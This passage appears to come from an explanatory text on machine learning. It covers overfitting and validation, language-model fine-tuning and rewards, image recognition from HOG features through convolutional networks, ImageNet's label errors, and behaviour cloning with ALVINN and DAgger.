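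One test of the procedure used a task that requires hidden units. Six inputs are each on or off, and the network must detect whether the pattern is symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 passes through all 64 possible patterns, a network with two hidden units had learned the task. In each hidden unit, mirror-image positions had weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern adds up to zero and leaves the unit off. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4, which ensures that no other pattern cancels out. For any asymmetrical pattern, one of the two units comes on and switches the output off. This solution came from training rather than from a programmer. The experiment could not show anything about new cases, because the training set contained every possible pattern.

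Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the best weights. It can stop at a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss although much better weights exist elsewhere. Rumelhart and colleagues reported that this was rarely a serious problem, and that they had seen it only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections let gradient descent avoid these poor minima. Their evidence was experience with small problems, not a proof, but the later success of networks with billions of weights is at least consistent with it.

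### Overfitting and validation

The same paper contains a small test of generalisation. The data consisted of 104 facts, such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer", about two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. After training on 100 of these facts, the network completed the other four correctly. Guessing among 24 people would almost never produce that result, so the network had learned something about how family relationships work. But four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, because a network that is right 80% of the time would get all four correct about two times in five.

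A model with a low training loss often does well on new cases, but not always. The logistic loss never quite reaches zero, and gradient descent keeps lowering it by adjusting any weight that helps. Suppose an email filter has one weight for every word, and the word "Gdansk" occurs in only one training message, which is spam and in which the weights of the other words cancel out. Every pass then raises the weight for "Gdansk", and no other message ever lowers it. With a learning rate of η = 1, the filter gives the message a spam probability of 0.91 after ten passes and 0.999 after a thousand. The training loss falls throughout, but because of that one email, a new message from a friend that mentions Gdansk now starts with odds of about a thousand to one in favour of spam.

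This is called overfitting, which means that the weights reflect accidents of the training set. It is more likely when features are rare, labels are wrong, or the model has many weights. Graham's filter guarded against it with a hand-written rule that ignored rare words. A more general remedy is to shrink every weight slightly after each change, so that only weights the data repeatedly reinforces stay large. Rumelhart and colleagues shrank theirs by 0.2% each time, but they did this to make the weights easier to interpret. With the same shrinkage once per pass, the weight for "Gdansk" would level off at about 4.7 instead of growing indefinitely.

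Developers can also stop training early. They set aside a second group of labelled examples, the validation set, and periodically measure the loss on it without using it to change the weights. Typically both losses fall at first, then the validation loss levels off and begins to rise while the training loss keeps falling. The developers keep the weights from just before the rise. They also use the validation loss to choose the learning rate, the size of the network and the amount of shrinkage.

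Each time a developer uses the validation set to choose between systems, its scores become less reliable as evidence of accuracy. If twenty filters are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the best of them will probably score about 95% on 100 validation emails by luck alone. A developer who picks that filter and reports its score overstates its accuracy, even without changing any weights. The final measurement therefore needs a test set that has not influenced any decision.

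Current work on language models uses the same division. While teaching Olmo 3 to handle long documents, Ettinger and colleagues used a collection of tests called RULER to guide their decisions and saved another, HELMET, for the finished models. On the longest documents, the larger Olmo 3 model ranked fourth of five comparable models on RULER and third of five on HELMET. If they had merely tuned the model to RULER, its rank should have dropped on HELMET, but it did not. They acknowledge that the separation was imperfect because the two collections share some of their easier tasks.

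### The next word-piece as the label

A language model starts its training with the same loop, and the label is the next token of a text. Olmo 3's main training stage used passages of 8,192 tokens, each of which contains 8,191 labelled examples.

The output needs more than two options. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the size of its vocabulary as 128,000 tokens. A network of this kind computes a score z for each token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

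pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

where pₖ is the probability of token k and the sum runs over all tokens j. The loss is −ln of the probability given to the token that really came next. A network that spread its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens would have a loss of 11.8. If the text runs "The cat sat on the" and the network gives "mat" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. The gradient for each score is once more the output minus the label: 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 for "mat", and simply pₖ for every other token. A step therefore raises the score of "mat" and lowers the rest, most of all those that had seemed likely. Backpropagation carries these errors down through the layers as before.

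The spam filter needed several passes over its two emails, whereas Olmo 3's first stage of training was a single pass over a collection in which some of the better documents appeared more than once. Developers control this stage largely by choosing the text. After that pass, the smaller model scored 23.5 on a group of mathematics tests. Training it on another 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the earlier amount but rich in mathematics, code and worked answers, raised the score to 59.8.

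The result of this stage is a base model, which continues texts. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add three more questions as if it were writing an exam paper. To get answers, developers fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which consist of a request and a good response. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that reads documents from images, writes the loss as

L = −E Σₜ ln π(yₜ | y₍<t₎, I, c)

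Here π is the probability the model gives to yₜ, the token at position t of the desired response. The vertical bar means "given", so this probability depends on the response so far (y₍<t₎), the image I and the instruction c. The sum runs over all the tokens of the response, and E is the average over the training examples. This is next-token prediction again, except that the input includes an image and an instruction, and the labels come from responses chosen as examples to follow rather than from text people wrote on the web.

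People write some demonstrations, but other models produce many of them. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) says that developers typically teach a model to use software tools with examples from a stronger "teacher" model. They must also decide which tokens count towards the loss. Earlier work often left out the text a tool returned, since the model does not have to produce it. The paper compared leaving this text out with including it and found no significant difference, so it counted every token.

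Fine-tuning has the same problem as the two emails, on a much larger scale. Training on new material moves weights on which older abilities depend, an effect that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual defence is to mix other examples in with the new material. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* describes including general image-and-text examples among the documents for this purpose. Ettinger and colleagues measured the effect of the mixture when they trained Olmo 3 on long documents. In an early experiment with two-thirds long documents and one-third short ones, the score on a set of general tests fell by 2.5 points. When they reversed the proportions, it fell by 0.8. Even with the reversed mixture, the smaller model's mathematics score fell from 59.8 to 54.4 in the final run.

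### What rewards add

Demonstrations teach a model to reproduce prepared answers, but *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that they give no direct information about how good the model's own answers are. Reinforcement learning provides this information by scoring those answers, and each update makes the ones that earned high rewards more likely. For mathematics, the reward can come from a short hand-written program that compares the final answer with the known one. For qualities such as helpfulness, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that developers commonly train a second network, the reward model, on outputs that people have ranked. The reward model is also trained by supervised learning, with human preferences as the labels.

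DeepSeek used a method that compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight solutions, each earning a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two are right, the average reward is 0.25. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the two solutions that beat the average and lowers it for the other six. The model can thus come to prefer reasoning that no demonstration contained. But if all eight solutions are wrong, their rewards all equal the average and the update favours none of them, whereas a single demonstration would have shown a way to the answer. This is a good reason to fine-tune first, so that the model already succeeds some of the time.

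Olmo 3's reasoning model was fine-tuned on demonstrations, then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, then trained with rewards for answers that a program could check. Ettinger and colleagues report gains at each stage. The order varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the released versions of several open models, and in one, Apertus 1.5, the rewards came before the paired answers. One variant of Olmo 3 went straight from the base model to rewards, though the base model had already trained on trillions of tokens of text, including worked solutions.

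DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for mathematics, programming and other fields, each first on demonstrations and then with rewards. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities for each next token in text that the single model had written. This last stage was again close to training on labelled examples, with the specialists providing the labels.

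## How does a system learn to recognise what is in an image?

The three-pixel rule for "cat" failed because one pixel's brightness carries little information about what a photograph shows. Until about 2012, most image recognition systems therefore used features that people had designed to summarise small regions of the image, and training determined only how to weigh those features.

### Histograms of edge directions

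Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs designed a successful set of features for finding people in photographs, which they published in 2005 as *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*. The features record how much edge a region contains in each direction. Take a patch of 16 pixels with a dark area at the upper left:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
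| Row 2 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Row 3 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Row 4 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

For each of the four inner pixels, the program subtracts the brightness on the left from the brightness on the right, and the brightness above from the brightness below. At row 3, column 2, both differences are 90 − 10 = 80. The overall change is √(80² + 80²) = 113, in a direction of 45°. At the other three inner pixels, the brightness changes by 80 from left to right and not at all from top to bottom, so the direction is 0°. (These changes are the "gradients" of the title. They are slopes in brightness and have nothing to do with the loss.)

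The program then sorts the pixels by the direction of their change into nine bins of 20° each, and every pixel adds the size of its change to its bin. In a simplified version of this step, the first bin gets 3 × 80 = 240, the bin for 40° to 60° gets 113 and the other seven get 0. The bins cover only half a circle, so a change from dark to bright counts the same as one from bright to dark. This solves the problem of the white cat in front of a dark curtain.

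Finally, the program divides the histogram by its overall size, √(240² + 113²) = 265, which leaves 0.90 and 0.43. If the light dims by a third, every difference shrinks by a third, but the two final numbers stay the same.

In the full method, as BINUS University (2017) describes it, the program examines a window of 64 by 128 pixels, computes a histogram for each cell of 8 by 8 pixels, and adjusts the histograms for contrast in overlapping blocks of four cells. This gives 105 blocks of 36 numbers each, or 3,780 numbers in all. In Ramalingam's *Human detection using histogram of oriented gradients*, only the last step, the classifier, involves training. The classifier is a weighted sum of the 3,780 numbers, much like the email filter.

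The method separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing test collection, so Dalal and Triggs assembled a harder one with more than 1,800 annotated images of people. They had compared several options for each stage, and according to the University of Washington's *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, plain subtraction was "good enough" and nine directions worked. They therefore used experiments to choose the features, but only from options that a person had thought of.

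### From a written filter to a learned one

A convolutional network begins with a similar calculation and leaves the numbers in it to training. Convolution places a small grid of weights, called a filter or kernel, over one part of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. It then repeats this at the next position. The following filter responds to vertical edges:

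−1  0  1

−1  0  1

−1  0  1

Over the first three rows and columns of the patch, the right side of the filter contributes 3 × 90 = 270 and the left side −3 × 10 = −30, so the output is 240. One column to the right, the output is also 240. One row down, the left side of the filter covers a bright pixel, and the output drops to 270 − 110 = 160. On an evenly lit wall, the weights cancel and the output is 0.

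The same nine weights apply at every position. If a cat moves ten columns to the right, the pattern of outputs moves with it, so the system does not have to learn to recognise ears separately at each position.

Suppose that nobody writes the nine numbers. Divide the brightness values by 100, and take two training patches. In the first, every row reads 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, and its label is 1. The second is its mirror image, with the label 0. The logistic unit from the email filter can use the nine pixels as inputs. With all its weights at zero, it outputs 0.5 for both patches, so the errors are −0.5 and 0.5. The gradient for each weight is again the error times the input, added up over the two patches:

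left column: −0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.4

middle column: −0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0

right column: −0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.4

One step with η = 1 changes every row of the filter to −0.4, 0, 0.4, which is the hand-written filter multiplied by 0.4. This filter came from two labels, and different labels would have produced a different one.

In a full network, backpropagation carries the error to each filter, and the filter's gradient is the sum of the contributions from every position in the image.

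### The 2012 contest

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. From 2010, its creators ran an annual contest in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The 2012 training set had 1,281,167 images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). A program could make five guesses per image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

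Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won in 2012 with a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, at 26.2%, used classifiers trained on elaborate summaries of hand-designed features. The Toronto group described its network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*:

1. The input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers.
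2. The first layer applies 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, at every fourth pixel.
3. Four more convolutional layers apply between 256 and 384 filters each to the outputs of the layer before. A ReLU follows every filter.
4. After three of these five layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest output in each small neighbourhood, so the exact position of a feature matters less.
5. Two layers of 4,096 units combine everything, and a final layer computes a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

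Convolution made this practical. The first layer has 290,400 outputs but only about 35,000 weights. Connecting every input to every output with a separate weight would have required about 44 billion weights.

The network still had 60 million weights, and overfitting was a serious problem. A label that picks one category out of 1,000 supplies about 10 bits of information, so all the labels together supplied about 12 million bits. To get more out of the labelled images, the group trained on random crops and mirror images of each photograph, and varied the colour and strength of the light. People know that a cat remains a cat when it moves or the light changes, and the group put that knowledge into the examples instead of writing it as a rule. The group also used a technique called dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each training step so that no unit could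 depend on another being present. Training took about 90 passes through the images and five to six days on two graphics cards.

The famous 15.3% error came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on 15 million images in 22,000 categories, so it somewhat overstates how well one network learned from the contest's labels. A single network trained only on the contest data had an error of 18.2%, still 8 points lower than that of the runner-up, which was itself an average of several classifiers.

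In a prologue to a later edition of the paper, the group concluded that with enough data and computation, "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks with many noisy cues. The contest supports this conclusion for the features, which the system learned. But people still designed the convolution, the pooling and the altered copies, all of which rest on human assumptions about images.

### What the layers respond to

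A filter in the first layer has one weight for each colour value it covers, so researchers can display it as a tiny picture. The Toronto group saw stripes and edges at various angles and widths, and coloured blobs. Their network ran on two graphics cards that exchanged data only at certain layers. The filters on one card largely ignored colour, while most of those on the other were colour-specific. Nobody had designed this division, but it appeared in every run, whatever the random starting weights.

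Filters in the middle layers are harder to inspect. In this network, a filter in the third layer takes in the outputs of 256 earlier filters rather than colours, so it cannot be displayed as a colour image. Researchers usually run many photographs through a network and collect the ones that make a unit respond most strongly. They tend to find corners and textures in the earlier layers and parts of objects, such as a dog's face, in the later ones. This method can mislead, since a unit that responds strongly to ten photographs of dogs' faces may be responding to fur. To check, researchers also cover parts of a photograph and measure how the response changes.

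The Toronto group treated the 4,096 outputs of the last hidden layer as coordinates and looked for the training photographs closest to each test photograph. The closest matches for a dog or an elephant showed the same kind of animal in various poses, although the pixels had little in common. The three-pixel rule could not recognise this kind of similarity. The published matches are illustrations rather than a measurement, but the group also found that removing any one of the middle layers lowered the network's accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

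### Training on captions and unlabelled images

Top-5 error has become too easy a test, and researchers now usually report how often a model's first guess is right. On the 2010 version of the contest, the Toronto network's first guess was right 62.5% of the time. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on the 2012 validation images, excluding images that show nothing from the 1,000 categories. The best model, EVA-02, scored 91.3%.

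Category labels now play a smaller part in training. SigLIP2, whose largest version scored 86.7%, learned from photographs and their captions. One network converts the image to a list of numbers, a second converts the text, and a score z measures how well the two lists match. The networks learn to classify each pairing of an image and a caption as correct or incorrect, using the same logistic loss as the email filter. A batch of 100 captioned photographs provides 100 correct pairings and 9,900 incorrect ones. To classify a new photograph, the model compares it with the names of all the categories and picks the best match.

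DINOv3, from Meta, learned its features from photographs without captions or labels. Its training rewarded similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. A model trained this way cannot name what is in an image until developers add a classifier trained on labelled examples. With such a classifier, DINOv3 scored 86.5%. EVA-02 also began with unlabelled images, using a caption-trained model as its teacher, and then learned from category labels.

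General-purpose chatbots can also classify images, but they did worse on this test, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 72.5%. Part of the gap has to do with the labels, which define what counts as a right answer.

### How ImageNet got its labels

Russakovsky and colleagues describe how the organisers collected the labels:

1. They chose 1,000 categories from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning.
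2. They entered each category's names into several image search engines, added broader terms ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into languages such as Chinese and Spanish.
3. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, received a definition of the category with a set of candidate images, and selected those that contained such an object.
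4. An image entered the collection if enough workers agreed. "Burmese cat" might need five votes, and "cat" far fewer.

The proposed label thus came from the search query, before anyone had looked at the image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, point out that the workers could only accept or reject the proposed label, and did not know what the other categories were. One photograph of a feather boa is labelled "quill". A worker who sees feathers and does not know that "feather boa" is a category might well accept that label.

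A single label also leaves out most of what a crowded photograph shows. If a desk holds a computer, a monitor and a keyboard, ImageNet's label names only one of them, and a model that names another is marked wrong. Tsipras and colleagues asked people to relabel 10,000 images and found objects from several categories in 2,156 of them. In 650 of those, most people chose a main object other than the labelled one.

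The organisers checked 1,500 test images themselves and found only 5 errors, or 0.3%. Later audits found many more, probably in part because the auditors judged which label fit best, not just whether the given one was acceptable. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a trained model to flag 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images as suspicious. Five workers judged each one, and their answers confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.8% of the whole set. Experts then examined a sample that included unflagged images and found errors in 16% of those, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%.

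That figure includes images for which the original label is right but another would be equally right. Without them, the estimate calculated from the experts' results is about 9%. This is closer to the 12% that Volkov and colleagues found when seven trained annotators relabelled the validation set. The 12% includes the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any category.

Volkov and colleagues also found more than one category in 33.3% of the images, while earlier audits had reported between 11% and 22%. Their annotators first labelled everything they could find, including objects a few dozen pixels wide. The results depended on how hard each person looked, so the team later told them to label only what stands out at first sight. The number of objects counted in a photograph therefore depends partly on the rules for what to count.

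Some of the errors make a perfect score impossible. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) lists pairs of categories that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports that the organisers removed duplicate images only within each category, so some photographs occur twice with different labels. A model gives identical images the same answer, so it must get at least one of them wrong.

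When researchers build a harder test from images that models get wrong, mislabelled images make up a larger share of it, because a model that correctly recognises the object in a mislabelled image is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) compared 5,464 images from ImageNet-Hard, a test of this kind, with the new annotations and found that 32% had no correct label.

### How a labelling convention becomes behaviour

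Suppose the training set contains 100 similar photographs of desks, each with a computer and a monitor, and 70 are labelled "desktop computer" and 30 "monitor". If p is the probability the network gives "monitor", the gradient for the "monitor" score, averaged over the 100 photographs, is p − 0.3, which is zero when p is 0.3. The trained network therefore gives "desktop computer" a probability of 0.7 and "monitor" 0.3, and its first guess for these photographs is always "desktop computer". Since both objects are in every photograph, this preference comes from the search queries that happened to find the photographs.

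A separate test set does not reveal this problem, because the organisers labelled it in the same way, so a network that has learned the convention scores higher on it.

Beyer and colleagues looked for this effect in real models. Using new labels from human raters, they calculated how often a model would match ImageNet's label if it picked at random among all the correct labels. For "desktop computer" the rate was about 30%, but two of the best models reached 71.1%. One category is weak evidence, because a model that labelled every desk "desktop computer" would score 100% on that category and lower on "monitor". However, across 253 ambiguous categories, the best models were more accurate than random choice would make them.

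Tsipras and colleagues give an example of how a model can use patterns in the labels to predict how an image is labelled. In most photographs of a *pickelhaube*, a spiked Prussian helmet, the wearer's uniform is more prominent than the helmet. Uniforms are common in images labelled "pickelhaube", but the helmets are rare in images labelled "military uniform". When both appear, "pickelhaube" is therefore the better guess at the label, even though people would say the photograph mainly shows a uniform.

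Models also learn mistakes in the labels. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on the mislabelled images for which workers had agreed on a correction. NASNet, a large network, came first when they scored it against the wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. These reversals probably exaggerate the effect, because a model that matches a wrong label cannot also match its correction, and because ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, suggested the corrections. On the full validation set, correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking.

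The comparison by Volkov and colleagues covers newer models and more kinds of training. The last two columns give accuracy against the revised labels for images with a single correct label.

| Model | All images, original labels | All images, revised labels | Images where the original label was right | Images where the original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 96.9% | 35.6% |
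| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% | 94.1% | 35.9% |
| SigLIP2 (largest) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 94.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% | 80.9% | 46.1% |

EVA-02 beats GPT-5.4 by 16 points on images that ImageNet labelled correctly, but trails it by more than 10 on those it mislabelled. One would expect this if models trained on ImageNet's labels also learn their errors. DINOv3 learned its features from unlabelled photographs but does about as badly as EVA-02 on the mislabelled images, so training only a final classifier on the labels may be enough to pick up the errors. While they worked, the annotators saw suggestions from caption-trained models and later from multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the annotators towards certain labels, which could explain some of the advantage of SigLIP2 and GPT-5.4.

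## How does a system learn to act from recorded decisions?

A system can learn to act in the same way that an image classifier learns from labelled photographs. In this method, called behaviour cloning, the inputs are situations and the labels are the actions that a demonstrator took in them. Unlike a classifier's answers, which have no effect on the next photograph, each decision in steering a car affects what the camera shows next, so one mistake can lead to others.

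ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) is an early and well-documented example. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University presented it at a conference in 1988. It steered the university's Navlab, a Chevrolet van fitted with a camera and computers.

### Training on simulated roads

The first version learned from artificial pictures of roads, drawn by a program Pomerleau wrote, rather than from a driver. He explains in *ALVINN* that real images of enough roads in enough kinds of light would have been hard to collect, and that moving the camera would have meant collecting them all again. The program drew 1,200 pictures and had nearly 200 adjustable settings, including the road's width and curvature and the size of shadows, according to his technical report on the same work, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989). Because the program set the road's position in each picture, it could also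 calculate the label, which was the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road 7 metres ahead.

The network had 1,217 inputs: 960 from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, 256 from a laser range finder, and one indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. It had 29 hidden units and 46 outputs, 45 of which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. After 40 passes through the training pictures, the network came within two output units of the correct direction on about 90% of new simulated roads. It then drove the real van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus, in sunny weather, at half a metre per second.

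Another group at Carnegie Mellon had written a road-following program by hand. It drove the same path about as accurately as Pomerleau's network and twice as fast, but it ran on a faster computer, so the difference in speed is weak evidence about the two methods. Pomerleau put more weight on development time, since training took half an hour and the other group had needed many months. The half hour doesn't include the time spent writing the road generator, which contained much of what he knew about roads.

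Networks trained in this way later drove at up to 1.8 metres per second in sunshine, rain and snow. But the computer took about six hours to draw the training pictures, and the network had trouble with sharp bends if the curves in the pictures were gentler than those of the real road. Pomerleau adds in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that roads with several lanes would have needed a far more complex picture generator.

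### Training on a driver's steering

By 1990 ALVINN was learning from real images while a person drove. The camera image was the input and the driver's current steering direction was the label, so this version was an example of behaviour cloning. Experience on the road had also shown that the network could be much smaller. Pomerleau writes in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the camera alone gave enough information to follow a road, so he removed the laser and the road-brightness input. The smaller network had 960 inputs, 5 hidden units and 30 steering outputs, with 960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 connections. If every hidden and output unit has a bias, the total is 4,985 weights, compared with about 37,000 in the first version.

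The label was a hill of values across the 30 outputs instead of a 1 for the right direction and 0 for the others. An output at a distance of d units from the right direction had the target

e^(−d²/10)

If the driver's direction fell halfway between two outputs, those two had targets of 0.98, their neighbours 0.80 and the next pair 0.54. When the road moved slightly in the image, the targets therefore changed only slightly. If one target had been 1 and the rest 0, the same movement could have required the network to turn one output off completely and the next one on. When the network drove, a program steered towards the centre of the hill of output values, which could also lie between two outputs.

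The network trained for about five minutes while a person drove at 4 miles per hour. It could then follow parts of the road not covered in training at up to 20 miles per hour. This was the van's top speed and more than twice as fast as any other sensor-based system had driven the van.

ALVINN later set a distance record in a faster vehicle. Pomerleau's doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), reports that a network trained on two miles of highway drove 21.2 miles at an average of 45 miles per hour while 14 cars overtook it. The run ended when the width of the road changed and the safety driver had to take over. The previous record, 12 miles, belonged to Ernst Dickmanns's group in Germany, whose hand-written program followed painted lane markings on a new stretch of autobahn closed to other traffic. That program could drive faster, at up to 60 miles per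 hour. Because the runs used different roads and vehicles, they can't be used to rank the two methods.

### What a good driver never shows

A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recorded images show the road from the middle. When the network drives, small errors take the van off centre, and the training set has no images like those the camera then produces and no examples of how to steer back.

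Pomerleau first considered having the driver swerve on purpose, but rejected the idea in his later chapter *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*. Someone would have had to switch training off whenever the van was leaving the centre and on again as it returned, or the network would also have learned to swerve off the road. The driver would also have had to swerve on many kinds of road, some with traffic.

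Instead, he used a program to make 14 altered copies of each camera image. The program shifted and rotated each copy to show roughly what the camera would have seen if it had been up to 0.6 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees.

Each altered image also needed a new label. The program assumed that the driver was aiming for a point on the road a fixed distance ahead, and worked out the curve that would take the van from its imaginary position to the same point. The centre of a turning circle of radius r lies r metres to the side of the van. If the target is l metres ahead and d metres to the side, it lies on the circle when

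r² = l² + (r − d)²

which gives

r = (l² + d²) / (2d)

Suppose the driver is going straight at 5 metres per second. Pomerleau's rule of thumb was to aim for the point the van would reach in two or three seconds, so l can be 10 metres. If the program makes the van appear half a metre too far right, then d is 0.5 metres, r is about 100 metres, and the new label is a gentle left turn. If the van also appears to point 3 degrees away from the road, d doubles to about 1.02 metres and the label becomes a turn of radius 49 metres.

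Fourteen of every fifteen labels therefore came from a hand-written formula applied to the driver's choice. The system learned from the driver where the van should go, but its examples of recovery came from geometry Pomerleau had designed.

Shifting an image leaves an empty strip along one edge. At first, the program filled this strip by stretching the nearest visible part of the scene sideways, which smeared the painted line at the edge of the road. The length of the smear closely matched the size of the steering correction, so the network learned to rely on it and drove badly on real images, which had no smears. When the program instead extended the lines in the direction of the road, the average steering error on 100 real test images fell from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

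Repetition caused another problem. After a long bend to the right, nearly all the most recent images had the label "right", and the network lost its ability to steer any other way, much as the email filter's second message undid what it had learned from the first. Pomerleau kept a store of 200 examples and replaced old ones using a rule that kept the average direction close to straight ahead.

He tested both remedies by training three networks on 150 metres of path that ended in a long right turn. Each then drove another 100 metres at 4 miles per hour.

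| Training examples | Average position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images only | Left the road on the right | – |
| Camera images and altered copies | 28.9 cm right of centre | 62.7 cm |
| The same, with the store of 200 | 2.7 cm right of centre | 14.8 cm |

Pomerleau attributes the first network's failure to the right turn at the end of its training, so the test doesn't show how much harm the missing recovery examples did on their own. In another test, when fewer leaves covered the path, a network with both remedies averaged 1.6 cm right of centre, with a standard deviation of 7.2 cm. A human driver averaged 4.0 cm, with a standard deviation of 5.5 cm. The network did well for five minutes of training, but the test covered only 100 metres at 5 miles per hour.

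Altered images help only with situations that a designer thinks of and can imitate. Pomerleau (1992) reports in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* that a four-minute drive includes few or no overtaking cars, and that the network could steer erratically when one appeared. He modelled such rare events and added them to the training images, a technique he used for the 21.2-mile run.

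### How errors accumulate

Suppose a system makes a mistake with probability ε = 0.001 at each step when it is in situations like those the demonstrator met. If its mistakes never led it out of such situations, a run of 100 steps would contain 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes on average.

Now suppose that after its first mistake the system is somewhere unfamiliar and does everything wrong from then on. Step t is then wrong if the system has made a mistake at any point up to and including step t, which has a probability of

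1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ ≈ εt

Adding this up over T steps gives approximately

ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

For 100 steps, this gives an average of about 5 wrong steps, or 4.9 without the approximation. About 90% of runs contain no mistakes. In the others, the first mistake comes halfway through on average, and the system gets every step after it wrong. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises the average to about 19 wrong steps, nearly four times as many.

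Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general limit on this damage. The later paper *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), states it as

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π* is the expert and π̂ is the model trained to imitate it. J is the total cost of a run, where each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the step is wrong. The chance that a run contains a mistake is at most Tε, and the first mistake can add at most T to the cost, so the expected extra cost is at most T²ε. In the example, this limit is 10 extra wrong steps, about twice the actual figure, because a mistake halfway through can affect only the second half of the run.

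In some tasks the average number of wrong steps grows with the square of the run's length, so nobody can prove a better general limit for plain behaviour cloning. But a particular system may do much better. If the van always gets back to the centre within five steps, each mistake leads to about 5 wrong steps, and a run of 100 steps contains about 0.5 wrong steps on average. The altered images were meant to teach this kind of recovery.

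A test set of recorded drives measures ε, the error rate in the demonstrator's situations. Because ε is 0.001 both for the system that recovers and for the one that stays lost, developers can tell them apart only by letting the system drive, on a road or in a simulator.

### Getting labels for the system's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that collects examples from the situations the system gets itself into:

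1. The expert performs the task, and the developers train a first model on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The model performs the task itself and records each situation it reaches. The expert may take some of the decisions in early rounds, so that a poor model doesn't spend all its time stuck.
3. The expert labels each of these situations with the right action.
4. The developers add the new examples to all the earlier ones and train a new model on the whole collection.
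5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the model that performs best in validation.

Under certain conditions on the loss, and with enough rounds and examples, one of the models satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1)

The term O(1) is an amount that does not grow with the length of the run. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If an expert driver can always correct the van's position within five steps, u is about 5 and the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². If one wrong action can send the van over a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the cost can again grow in proportion to T².

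The error rate ε_N also differs from the earlier ε. It is the error of the best single model on the situations from all the rounds, including awkward ones the expert would never have reached, so it may well be higher. But even if it were 0.003, the main term for 100 steps with u = 5 would be 1.5 wrong steps, far below 4.9.

In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, a human expert supplied the steering for each image, and a model learned to imitate the expert using a weighted sum of pixel colours. The track floated in space, so a bad turn meant a fall. Training on more of the expert's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never fell after 15 rounds.

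Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in *Super Mario Bros.*, where the expert was a planning program. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A model trained only on the expert's games often ended up pressed against an obstacle and did not jump, because its training examples included no such situation. DAgger added these situations to the training set, labelled with the correct buttons. The best version covered an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of roughly 4,250.

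DAgger helps less when a system's decisions have little effect on its later inputs. In a test on handwritten words, the model read one letter at a time and used its previous answer as a clue to the next. It identified 82% of letters correctly without that clue, 83.6% after training with correct previous letters and 85.5% with DAgger. Each letter's image stayed the same whatever the model had answered before, so one mistake could have only a limited effect on later answers.

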